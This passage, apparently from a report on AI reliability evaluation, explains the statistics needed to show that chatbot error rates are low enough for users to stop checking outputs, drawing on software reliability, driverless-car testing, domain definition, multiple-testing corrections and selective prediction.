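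Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If questions come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions count as about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Suppose a developer writes 300 postage questions and rephrases each in ten ways. If the correlation is 0.5, the 3,000 questions count as about 545, and a perfect score gives a bound of 0.55% instead of 0.1%. If all ten versions of a question always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 questions count as only 300.

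Asking the same question again may add even less evidence. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each question in several physics tests. On one question, which asked for the sum of three numbers, the model found the correct numbers all four times but added their reciprocals instead. Because these attempts were all at the same question, they test how consistently the model answers it and can't be counted as four trials of its error rate across physics.

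Test questions that the model saw during training are weak evidence about how it will do on new ones, because it may remember the answers. If half of 3,000 test questions were in the training data, a perfect score is evidence from only 1,500 questions, and the upper bound on the error rate doubles to 0.2%. *TheoPhysEval* used unpublished problems for this reason, but some contributors had used AI tools to help solve them, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out a leak. Their systems also did almost as well without web search as with it, even on problems that depend on formulas from particular papers, which they take to mean that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. That knowledge is useful to a physicist, but because of it, a test question adapted too closely from a published paper may measure recall.

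Checking the results repeatedly makes a lucky pass more likely. If a chatbot's true error rate is exactly 1%, it has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 299 questions. A developer trying to show that the rate is below 1% might plan to stop there if the score is perfect, continue to 473 questions after one error, and continue to 628 after a second. One error in 473 questions or two in 628 would also put the upper bound on the error rate below 1%. The overall chance of a false pass is then about 9%, although the developer would report 95% confidence at whichever total the chatbot passed. A developer may check early if it divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the planned checks beforehand, but each check then has to meet a stricter standard.

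The same thing happens when a developer tests one version after another. If it tries 14 versions that all have an error rate of 1%, each on a fresh set of 299 questions, there is about an even chance that at least one will get a perfect score. If it reuses the same questions, it may also unintentionally tune the system to them.

Choosing the threshold afterwards has a similar effect, as it does with the margin of a non-inferiority trial. A developer could also redraw the boundary of the domain to leave out the questions its system got wrong. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) argue in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that when analyses are plentiful and easy to produce, researchers must account for how they selected the one they report. Some late changes are reasonable. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they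 adjusted the answer key to accept the systems' choices. But in a test that decides whether people can stop checking, a developer shouldn't be free to make such changes alone after seeing its own system's answers.

### Errors in the reference standard

The reference standard, the source of correct answers used for grading, can be less reliable than the system under test. Chandra and colleagues initially thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every case.

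Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they asked physicists at Yale and elsewhere to review questions from six widely used tests. Of 308 apparent errors, they traced 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to faulty grading and only 19 to the models. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, an equal quantity. On the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult academic questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, though the second figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that the reviewers kept.

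A faulty answer key also limits how low an error rate a test can show. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect system will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 trials, and the upper bound on its error rate will be about 1.4% instead of 0.1%. The developer would naturally want to re-examine those 30. But if graders recheck only failed answers, the system's score can rise but never fall. On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where every attempt had failed, so they would not have found wrong answers that the graders had accepted. Their review was a sensible way to check whether low scores were misleading, but it can't support a claim that errors are rare.

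Missed errors are the more dangerous grading mistake here, because they lead the developer to stop advising checks that people need. If graders catch only 80% of the system's errors, 3,000 apparently perfect answers count as only 2,400, and the bound is 0.125%. The developer can estimate the graders' catch rate by planting known errors among the answers, provided that these are as hard to spot as the system's own. Letting a model help write the answer key is also risky. Tam (2026), in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, a guide for national statistical offices, notes that when the same tool produces a method and the check on it, a shared error can cancel out and leave an apparent pass. The weakest independent check Tam describes is a second session of the same model, and a model from another company is better. The strongest is a source outside AI, such as a human reviewer who took no part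 in the work or data with an independently known answer.

Ansari and colleagues excluded or repaired ambiguous questions, which is right for measuring skill at physics. But a test of whether users can skip checking should keep ambiguous questions, because users ask them. Running more trials doesn't fix a sample that leaves them out. Sosa and Betancourt prove more generally that if two states of the world would produce exactly the same data, no one could tell from any amount of that data which one is true.

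### Why serious errors need their own bound

An overall error rate is weak evidence of how often the most serious errors occur. Suppose a test of 3,000 answers finds 20 small mistakes and no serious ones. The upper bound is just under 1% for all errors and 0.1% for serious ones. The low overall rate doesn't establish that serious errors are much rarer than 0.1%. If one answer in 2,000 contained a serious error, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none in 3,000.

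The limit for serious errors is also usually much stricter. With a check that costs $1 and an error that costs $100,000, the decision rule allowed one extra error in 100,000 outputs. Showing a rate that low would take about 300,000 trials without such an error. A random sample can also contain very few of the questions where serious errors can occur. If 2% of the questions put to a medical chatbot concern doses of dangerous medicines, 3,000 random questions will include about 60 of them. Finding no errors in those 60 gives an upper bound of nearly 5% on the error rate for such questions. A developer should therefore sample more of them and weight the results when calculating the overall rate.

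The developer has to define what counts as a serious error before testing starts. Otherwise a grader may be inclined to call an error minor because calling it serious would make the system fail the test.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced an extreme form of this problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours before failing. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

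Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli analyzed data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Assuming the trend continued, they calculated that the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for flight, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Removing a bug also creates a new program, so the old test results no longer describe it directly. The same is true when an AI developer retrains a model to correct errors found in a test.

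Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than people use them. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate falls from over a million years to about 16 months. They thought this would seldom help, partly because checking an output often takes longer than producing it. A chatbot is fairly close to the exception, because a developer can generate a million answers quickly, and one error in 10,000 answers is an easier target than one in a billion flights. Grading the answers is the slow part. If an expert needs ten minutes for each answer, grading the 30,000 needed to show an error rate below one in 10,000 takes 5,000 hours, which a large company can afford. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million answers and about 250 years of full-time work. For postage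 prices, a program could do nearly all the grading by looking up the official table.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing several kinds of evidence, including tests, records of past bugs and good engineering practice. Even combined, the evidence fell far short of what some critical systems required. Other writers later took the paper to mean that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000. But in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected any fixed limit, because what testing can show depends on the system and the money available. They also observed that faster computers had made much larger tests possible, so it mattered more whether the test equipment and the source of correct answers were trustworthy.

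### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars are a more recent example. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a car would have to drive to show that it was safe. At the time, US traffic killed about 1.1 people for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far longer, because the tester has to count enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart. Their estimates ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the question. They concluded that test driving alone could not show before release how often the cars would kill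 or injure people.

A decade later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered about the distance in their simplest example. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The injury and airbag counts in the table are approximations calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The expected number of deaths comes from the national rate above.

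| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing any injury | 1,025 | 185 |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 435 | 78 |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Deaths | 3 | no separate count in these figures |

The cars have driven easily far enough to settle the first two comparisons, because chance can't plausibly explain differences that large. The distance also settles the third, though less precisely. With three crashes, the upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8, or 13% of the human figure, so the cars had at least 87% fewer such crashes if the human benchmark is right. The distance is still too short to compare deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 270 million miles, so even if Waymo caused none over that distance, this would only just show that it was no worse. Waymo would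 need about 550 million miles without a death to show that it had halved the rate.

No distance can settle whether the benchmark is fair or whether the results apply elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. An average over cities can also hide a local problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, the rate was higher than for humans. (A claim that covers many AI domains at once has a similar weakness.)

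A tester might be able to use common accidents to predict rare ones. When the RAND report appeared, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016) suggested counting crashes of every kind. By the reading of Bishop, a software safety specialist, the report's graph showed that about a million miles would be enough to compare the crash rate with that of human drivers, and 100 cars could cover that distance in a year. Seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, whoever was driving. This is a reasonable argument for cars, because the link between a crash and a death is partly physical and engineers understand it well. A chatbot's small mistakes have no such link to its dangerous ones. A model that never misspells the name of a medicine may still fail to ask about kidney disease before suggesting a dose.

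### Evidence about the design

So far, the calculation has used only the test results. Bayesian statistics can also include what the tester knew before the test. It starts with a prior, the probability that a claim is true given that earlier knowledge, and updates it with the results. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor uses this approach in reply to Kalra and Paddock. The contributor argues that nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that the engineers already have.

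A prior reduces the amount of testing needed most for people who are already confident, as developers tend to be about their own products. Suppose a chatbot either never makes errors in its domain or makes them in 0.1% of its answers, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that it never does. If its engineers were 90% sure before the test, about 750 correct answers in a row are enough. If they were 50% sure, they need about 2,900, and if they were 20% sure, about 4,300.

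The usefulness of this approach depends on where the prior comes from. Suppose a postage chatbot identifies the weight and destination, and an ordinary program then looks up the price in the official table. Engineers can inspect that program and test it on every entry, so they have good reason to think it returns the right price for the details it receives. The remaining tests can concentrate on whether the chatbot identifies those details correctly. If a model instead produces the price from memory, engineers have no such step to inspect. They may know that the model did well on other tests or that earlier versions were accurate, but this is much weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a developer's success with similar products adds only modestly to the evidence from a long test without failures.

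Someone with no prior knowledge of the error rate can't safely predict error-free performance far beyond the test. If they consider every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely and see *n* right answers in a row, the probability that the next *n* will all be right is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is about one half when *n* is large. After 3,000 right answers, they should consider the next 3,000 about as likely as not to contain an error.

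Even the contributor who favours the Bayesian approach for cars concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. An AI developer can use design evidence to decide which questions to test most. To justify a smaller test, it should persuade someone who doesn't profit from the product that its prior is reasonable, and also publish the result under a more sceptical prior.

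### A minimum test protocol

A developer that wants to drop its advice to check can prevent most of these problems by making its decisions before it sees any results. At a minimum, it should do the following:

1. Write down the domain, the exact version of the system and the wording of the statement that it wants to make to users.
2. Set a limit for all errors and a stricter one for serious errors, with a definition of "serious" that graders can apply.
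3. Choose the number of questions and the number of errors that will count as a pass. Tam likewise requires the person responsible for a statistical method to set its acceptance thresholds before testing starts.
4. Have an outside party draw questions at random from recent real use, with no more than one from each user, and add extra questions from the riskiest parts of the domain. Messy and ambiguous requests stay in.
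5. Keep the questions sealed, so that nobody who builds or adjusts the system sees them and the system can't train on them.
6. Have at least two qualified people grade each answer independently, without knowing what result the developer needs. They should check accepted answers as carefully as rejected ones, and the outside party should plant some wrong answers to measure how many they miss. If they can't agree whether an answer is right, it counts as an error.
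7. Fix the stopping rule. The developer may stop early only at the points that it named in advance. If the system fails, the developer publishes the failure and uses new questions for the next attempt.

For the postage chatbot, the limits might be 1% for all errors and 0.1% for errors that could make someone miss an important deadline. With 3,000 random questions, the chatbot would pass if it made no more than 20 errors in total and no serious ones. Because it must meet both limits, adding the second doesn't increase its chance of passing by luck. A chatbot with half the permitted overall error rate and a tenth of the permitted serious error rate would pass about two times in three. With 6,300 questions and up to two serious errors allowed, the same chatbot would pass about 97% of the time. If two people each spent five minutes on every answer, grading the longer test would take 1,050 hours,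 or about half a year of one person's work.

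## What counts as a domain, and why a claim about everything needs more

The first step in such a protocol is to write down the domain. If the domain is too broad, a good average can hide the questions on which the system often fails. If it is too narrow, users won't remember what it covers. Postage prices within one country are easy to define as a domain, but most subjects that people ask about have less obvious boundaries.

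### Three tests of a usable domain

A domain is usable if it meets three conditions:

- The developer can sample from it. There must be some way to draw questions at random from everything people ask in the domain, because the upper confidence bound describes only the set that the tester drew from.
- Errors are reasonably uniform within it. Error rates always vary a little, but no recognisable kind of request or group of users should have a rate well above the limit.
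- Users can tell whether a request belongs to it. They must be able to do this without expert knowledge and before they rely on the answer.

Errors in "arithmetic" are not uniform, even though it seems to meet all three conditions, since a tester can generate endless sums and everyone recognises one. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on multiplication without a calculator. It got every product right when neither number was above 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. Sato calls the largest size at which a model makes no errors its zero-error horizon. The test covered all of the nearly 16,000 products inside the horizon, so the result needs no confidence bound, but it holds only for one exact wording and settings that make the model repeat the same answer. One version of Qwen2.5, an open model, had a horizon of 26 with one wording and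 43 with another. Users word their questions as they like, so a developer can't use the horizon as a boundary.

A calculator could remove the horizon, but Sato notes that a model may still do a small sum itself or misuse the calculator's result. A more usable domain would be "sums for which the product shows that it used the calculator". This would not cover working out how much paint a room needs, because the model also has to decide what to multiply.

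"Drug interactions" is a harder case. A tester can sample from it, since 2,000 medicines make about two million pairs. But users may not realise that grapefruit juice or a herbal remedy belongs in the domain, and errors probably cluster in the rarer pairs. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that models are more likely to invent information about concepts that appear less often in their training data. A usable version might cover only pairs of medicines on a published list, with the answer taken from a named database. It would have to exclude people whose other medicines or illnesses change the answer.

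People know when they are asking for a summary of a document they supplied, and they can check the summary against it. Dilmegani reports in *HALC-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100% on a 204-question test of whether models invent evidence for a figure that is not in the document. That is impressive, though the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A summary can also go wrong by leaving out a clause that matters to the reader, which is more likely with a 300-page lease than with a one-page letter. "Dates and amounts in documents of up to 20 pages" would be a better domain than "summaries".

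"US tax law" meets the conditions least well. It includes both the standard deduction, which anyone can look up, and the sale of a building by a partnership. The rules change every year. A person who sells old furniture online may not know that the sale raises a tax question. Accuracy also depends on how a question is worded. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording test questions lowered accuracy in law by 19.8 percentage points, a drop that only ethics matched. The federal standard deduction for a given year and filing status would be a usable domain.

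The usable domains are all much narrower than the subjects they came from. Each is defined by a task, and often by a source for the answer, such as a calculator or a database, which makes it easier to test and to recognise.

### How an average hides a bad region

Suppose 95% of the requests in a domain have an error rate of 0.1% and the other 5% have a rate of 10%.

| Requests | Number in 10,000 | Error rate | Wrong answers |
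|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,500 | 0.1% | 9.5 |
| Hard | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | about 0.6% | 59.5 |

The average looks good, but the hard requests produce 84% of the errors. Someone who asks 20 hard questions has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Under the postage test's overall limit of 20 errors in 3,000 random questions, this system would pass about three times in four.

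The average also depends on what people ask. If the share of hard requests doubled to 10%, the average would rise to about 1.1% without any change in the model. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, suggest how much the mix can matter. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports that about 1% or less of the model's claims were wrong on three public sets of factual questions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives a figure of 4.5% for real ChatGPT conversations. Differences in grading may explain part of the gap, but a developer that relied on the public sets could have underestimated the error rate its users saw by a factor of four or more.

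The same arithmetic applies to groups of users. Suppose 97% of a postage chatbot's customers write in the country's main language and get wrong answers 0.5% of the time, while the rest write in other languages and get them 8% of the time. The average is about 0.7%, which is below a 1% limit. A random sample of 3,000 questions would include only about 90 in other languages, so the developer needs a separate, larger sample of those, as with questions about dangerous medicines, or it has to limit the statement to the main language. *FactNet* (2026), a multilingual collection of facts for testing models, reports hallucination rates separately for three tiers of languages.

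People without professional training may also get worse answers than the average suggests. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court often describe their claims in lay terms or rely on popular misconceptions about the law, which plausibly leads to more errors. It suggests that the model is most likely to fail by accepting the user's mistaken premise and building on it. This expectation is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but it gives developers a reason to test lay users separately from lawyers.

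A developer can't keep dividing users into smaller groups, because each group needs hundreds of graded answers. It should choose the groups before the test, based on what it knows about where models fail and where errors do the most harm. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) similarly registered its hypotheses before scoring any answers, predicting that models fail more often on niche questions than on general ones and give lay and expert users answers of different quality. If errors cluster somewhere unexpected, the developer should test the pattern on new questions, since some clusters will appear by chance.

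### Whether models have any region without errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) looked for regions where users could safely rely on the answers of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The study covered addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule, with 15 wordings for each type of task. It ranked the questions by how hard people would expect them to be. If models failed only on hard questions, users could safely rely on them for easy ones.

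The models failed more often on harder questions, but they also failed on very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. It came closest to having a safe region on easy science questions, which it answered almost perfectly. Newer models declined to answer less often and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead. People reviewing the outputs reliably caught errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify.

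Zhou and colleagues did not test models that use external tools or extended reasoning, as leading models now do. Their study is therefore better evidence about how reliability can fail than about where it fails today.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 500 opening questions, each with two follow-ups, about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. They told the models to cite sources for factual claims, and an automated judge checked whether the sources existed and supported the claims. For programming, the judge looked for packages and functions that did not exist. The table gives the share of claims that failed, except for programming, where it gives the share of whole responses that failed.

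| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

These rates overstate how often an ordinary answer is wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, and a true claim counts as a failure if the cited source doesn't support it. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search cited a wrong or nonexistent source for only 7.0% of claims, but for 29.5% the source did not support the claim. The judge also disagreed with human graders on about 12% of such decisions. Stronger models have since replaced both models.

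How failures vary across domains is more informative than the overall failure rate. Web search cut Claude's failures on medical guidelines by about two thirds but made little difference in programming, so a change of tools can change the domains in which a model is reliable. Except in programming, failures also became more common later in a conversation, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes. A test of first answers therefore doesn't support a claim about later ones.

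Subject may matter less than rarity. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found no clear difference between subjects, but models did much worse on little-known artworks and papers than on made-up ones, which they more often declined to discuss. *PhantomBench* instead reports that models treat made-up concepts much as they treat rare ones. Until this disagreement is resolved, a developer should test on real rare facts rather than substitute invented items, which are easier to produce.

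More recent models still make factual errors when they answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that gives credit for right answers, subtracts wrong ones and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and had a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 11% of the time and otherwise gave a partial answer or declined. This implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, so it was safer to leave unchecked than Claude Fable 5.1, even though it answered fewer questions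 correctly.

None of these studies found a broad subject without errors, but no errors were observed in some small regions, such as Sato's multiplications. A developer only needs a region where errors are rare. It has to find that region by testing, because neither the name of a subject nor how easy a question looks reliably shows where errors are rare.

### The case for a claim about everything

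A developer might still prefer a single global statement that users need not routinely check any output. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A capable model's accuracy comes mainly from a general ability, not from separate skills in each subject.
2. A model that is accurate across a broad sample of subjects will therefore be accurate in subjects that nobody tested.
3. Users can't follow a long list of rules about which outputs to check.
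4. Therefore, once a model does well enough across a broad sample, its developer should drop the advice for everything.

Premise 1 is partly right. General ability raises accuracy on average, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum in each subject. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, larger and newer models from the same company generally failed less often in every subject. But a model that knows more isn't necessarily wrong less often, as the comparison between Claude and Gemini shows. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, no model led in all six of its broad subject areas, and it advises people to choose a model by use case when knowledge matters. *The Hot Mess of AI* adds that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, and that larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings.

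Error rates differ little between subjects, which supports premise 2, but only for questions about equally obscure facts. Untested subjects are likely to include many obscure ones, since testers tend to write questions about things they have heard of. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It is describing its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour rather than factual errors, but the same caution applies to accuracy.

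Premise 3 is probably true. People often ignore even a single notice, so a list of 40 safe domains would help few of them. But this is only an argument for simple advice, and "check everything" is as simple as "check nothing". The product can also apply the rules on the user's behalf by marking the outputs that need no check. (Marking outputs by how confident the system is in each one requires a different kind of evidence.)

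To stop advising users to verify outputs, a developer needs to show only that errors are rare enough for the stakes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* cites theoretical work arguing that language models can't avoid hallucinations entirely, but this would rule out only a claim that outputs are never wrong. The more serious problem with a claim about everything is that it includes the requests with the highest stakes. An error rate of 1% might be acceptable for questions about postage, but the claim also covers doses of blood thinners, so the system has to meet the stricter limit for those too.

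A global claim therefore needs evidence that every domain meets its own limit, not evidence about the average. Suppose a developer divides requests into 100 domains and will make the claim only if all of them pass at 95% confidence. A false claim is no more likely than with one domain, because any domain that exceeds its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good system will usually fail. If it has a 97% chance of passing in each domain, it has only about a 5% chance of passing in all 100. To have a 95% chance of passing in all of them, it would need a 99.95% chance in each, which requires either far more questions per domain or error rates far below the limits.

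Some requests will fit none of the 100 domains. The developer would need to grade a random sample of these too, and to show that the system recognises unfamiliar requests and declines or warns the user when it is likely to be wrong. The sample still can't include uses that people find after it is taken.

When mistakes could be serious, it is better for a developer to list the domains where users no longer need to verify outputs than to list the domains where they still do. A short list of exceptions, such as medicine, law and money, would be an easily remembered compromise, but it treats every request the developer failed to foresee as safe. With a list of safe domains, the advice to verify still applies to those requests.

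### What separate claims cost

A claim about a single domain can also mislead, because users can misread the domain's boundary even when it is clearly defined. A customer who knows that the chatbot is reliable on domestic postage may ask about a parcel to an overseas territory, which the postal service may charge at a different rate.

Trust can also spread to subjects that nobody tested. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. Across almost 19,000 such responses, people generalised in consistent ways. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they didn't change their minds at all, so trust spreads between questions that seem related rather than to everything.

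Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to use it only for arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gets more wrong answers than the first user, although the second model is at least as good on every question. The researchers found a similar effect when they combined their model of people's beliefs with the real performance of language models. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

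Telling users that a system is reliable in one domain might affect them the same way as seeing it answer correctly. The study didn't test such statements, so a developer should. It could show the statement to some users and not to others, then compare how often each group checks answers just outside the domain. If the users who saw the statement check less, the extra errors they miss are part of the harm the claim causes.

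Testing many domains also produces false licences, where a domain passes although its true error rate is not below the limit. If 100 domains all have error rates exactly at the limit, about five will pass at 95% confidence, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The share of licences that are false can be higher than 5%. If 20 of the 100 domains are excellent and all pass, while the other 80 are at the limit, about four of the 80 will also pass, so about one licence in six will be false.

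The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of domains, which keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below 5%. With 100 domains, each must pass at 99.95% confidence. To show that an error rate is below 1%, the developer then needs about 760 correct answers in a row in each domain instead of 300, or 76,000 in total instead of 30,000.

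A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of passing domains that should have failed. It needs fewer questions when many domains are truly within the limit. A developer could reasonably use it for postage prices and library opening hours, where a false licence does little harm, and keep the stricter correction for domains where a false licence could injure people. Most false licences will go to domains only slightly worse than the limit, since a system with an error rate of 2% has about one chance in 400 of answering 299 questions without a mistake. With either method, the developer has to publish how many domains it tested, including those that failed, or nobody else can tell whether it made the right correction.

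### How driverless cars limit their claims

Makers of driverless cars already make bounded claims by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition from SAE, an engineering society, which covers restrictions on place, weather and time of day as well as features of the road and traffic. In examples from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, a slow shuttle might drive set routes in a city among pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system might drive only on a divided four-lane road in dry weather. The domain determines which situations engineers have to test, so the shuttle needs tests with cyclists that the motorway system does not.

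A maker must show that its car drives safely within the domain. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the maker must also show that the car detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by minimising the risk itself. A maker that can't show that the car is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow them.

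An AI developer could adopt the same scheme. A postage chatbot would have to answer accurately inside its domain, recognise that a question about lithium batteries falls outside it, and then restore the advice to check or decline to answer. Each step needs its own test. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 requests are inside the domain, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the other 1,000 are outside it, with an error rate of 10%. The requests inside the domain produce nine wrong answers. If the chatbot mistakes 5% of the outside requests for inside ones, it will wrongly tell 50 people that they don't need to check, and about five of them will get a wrong answer. These boundary mistakes raise the number of unchecked errors by more than half, from nine to about 14, without changing the chatbot's accuracy inside the domain.

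The driving standards also have an equivalent of the global claim. SAE grades automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car needs no human driver within its domain, while a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. The international standard for describing these domains, which iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* summarises, applies mainly to levels 3 and 4. A level 5 car has no domain limits to describe, so its maker would have to show that it was safe on every kind of road.

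The comparison with cars is weaker at the boundary of the domain. A car can measure rain and its own position, and a fleet operator can refuse a trip outside the permitted area. The guide to describing domains from AVSC, an industry group, was written with such fleets in mind, not privately owned cars. A chatbot has to infer from a few words whether a request is inside its domain, and the user may have left out the detail that puts it outside. For example, someone who asks the price of sending a two-kilogram parcel may not mention that it contains batteries. A developer should therefore test the boundary with incomplete requests like this, and have the chatbot ask about the contents when the answer depends on them.

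## Evidence attached to a single answer

Tax law was hard to turn into a usable domain because a chatbot may answer most tax questions correctly and a scattered few badly. A developer could instead judge answers one at a time, with the chatbot marking those that need no check and keeping the usual advice to verify the rest. Users would see the mark, so they wouldn't have to remember where a domain ends. But the developer would need evidence that marked answers are rarely wrong.

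### Answering only when confident

The simplest mark depends on a confidence score. A developer can calculate one from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, ask the model how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. A score is well calibrated if it matches observed accuracy, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right.

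Selective prediction uses such a score to decide which questions to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that produces an answer and a selector that gives it only if the model is confident enough. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Instead of refusing the others, a chatbot can answer them and keep its advice to check. The table shows how this might work for 10,000 tax questions and a well-calibrated score.

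| Lowest score that earns a mark | Marked answers | Wrong marked answers | Error rate of marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 830 | 8.3% |
| 70% | 9,000 | 430 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 7,000 | 130 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 4,000 | 12 | 0.3% |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% cuts the error rate to about a sixth of what it was. It also removes the mark from 3,000 answers, about 2,880 of which were right.

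The score has to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, which is different from being calibrated. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a score of 95%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot whose scores are always 20 points too high is poorly calibrated, but raising the threshold fixes the problem.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on eight datasets and found that their confidence was poorly calibrated. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error ranged from 3% on extracting data into a fixed format to 80% on one set of factual questions. The models were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. They were small or fairly old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

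Kotte's formula for the least that a system must leave unmarked applies to any model. If its overall error rate is *μ* and the limit for marked answers is *α*, the unmarked share must be at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

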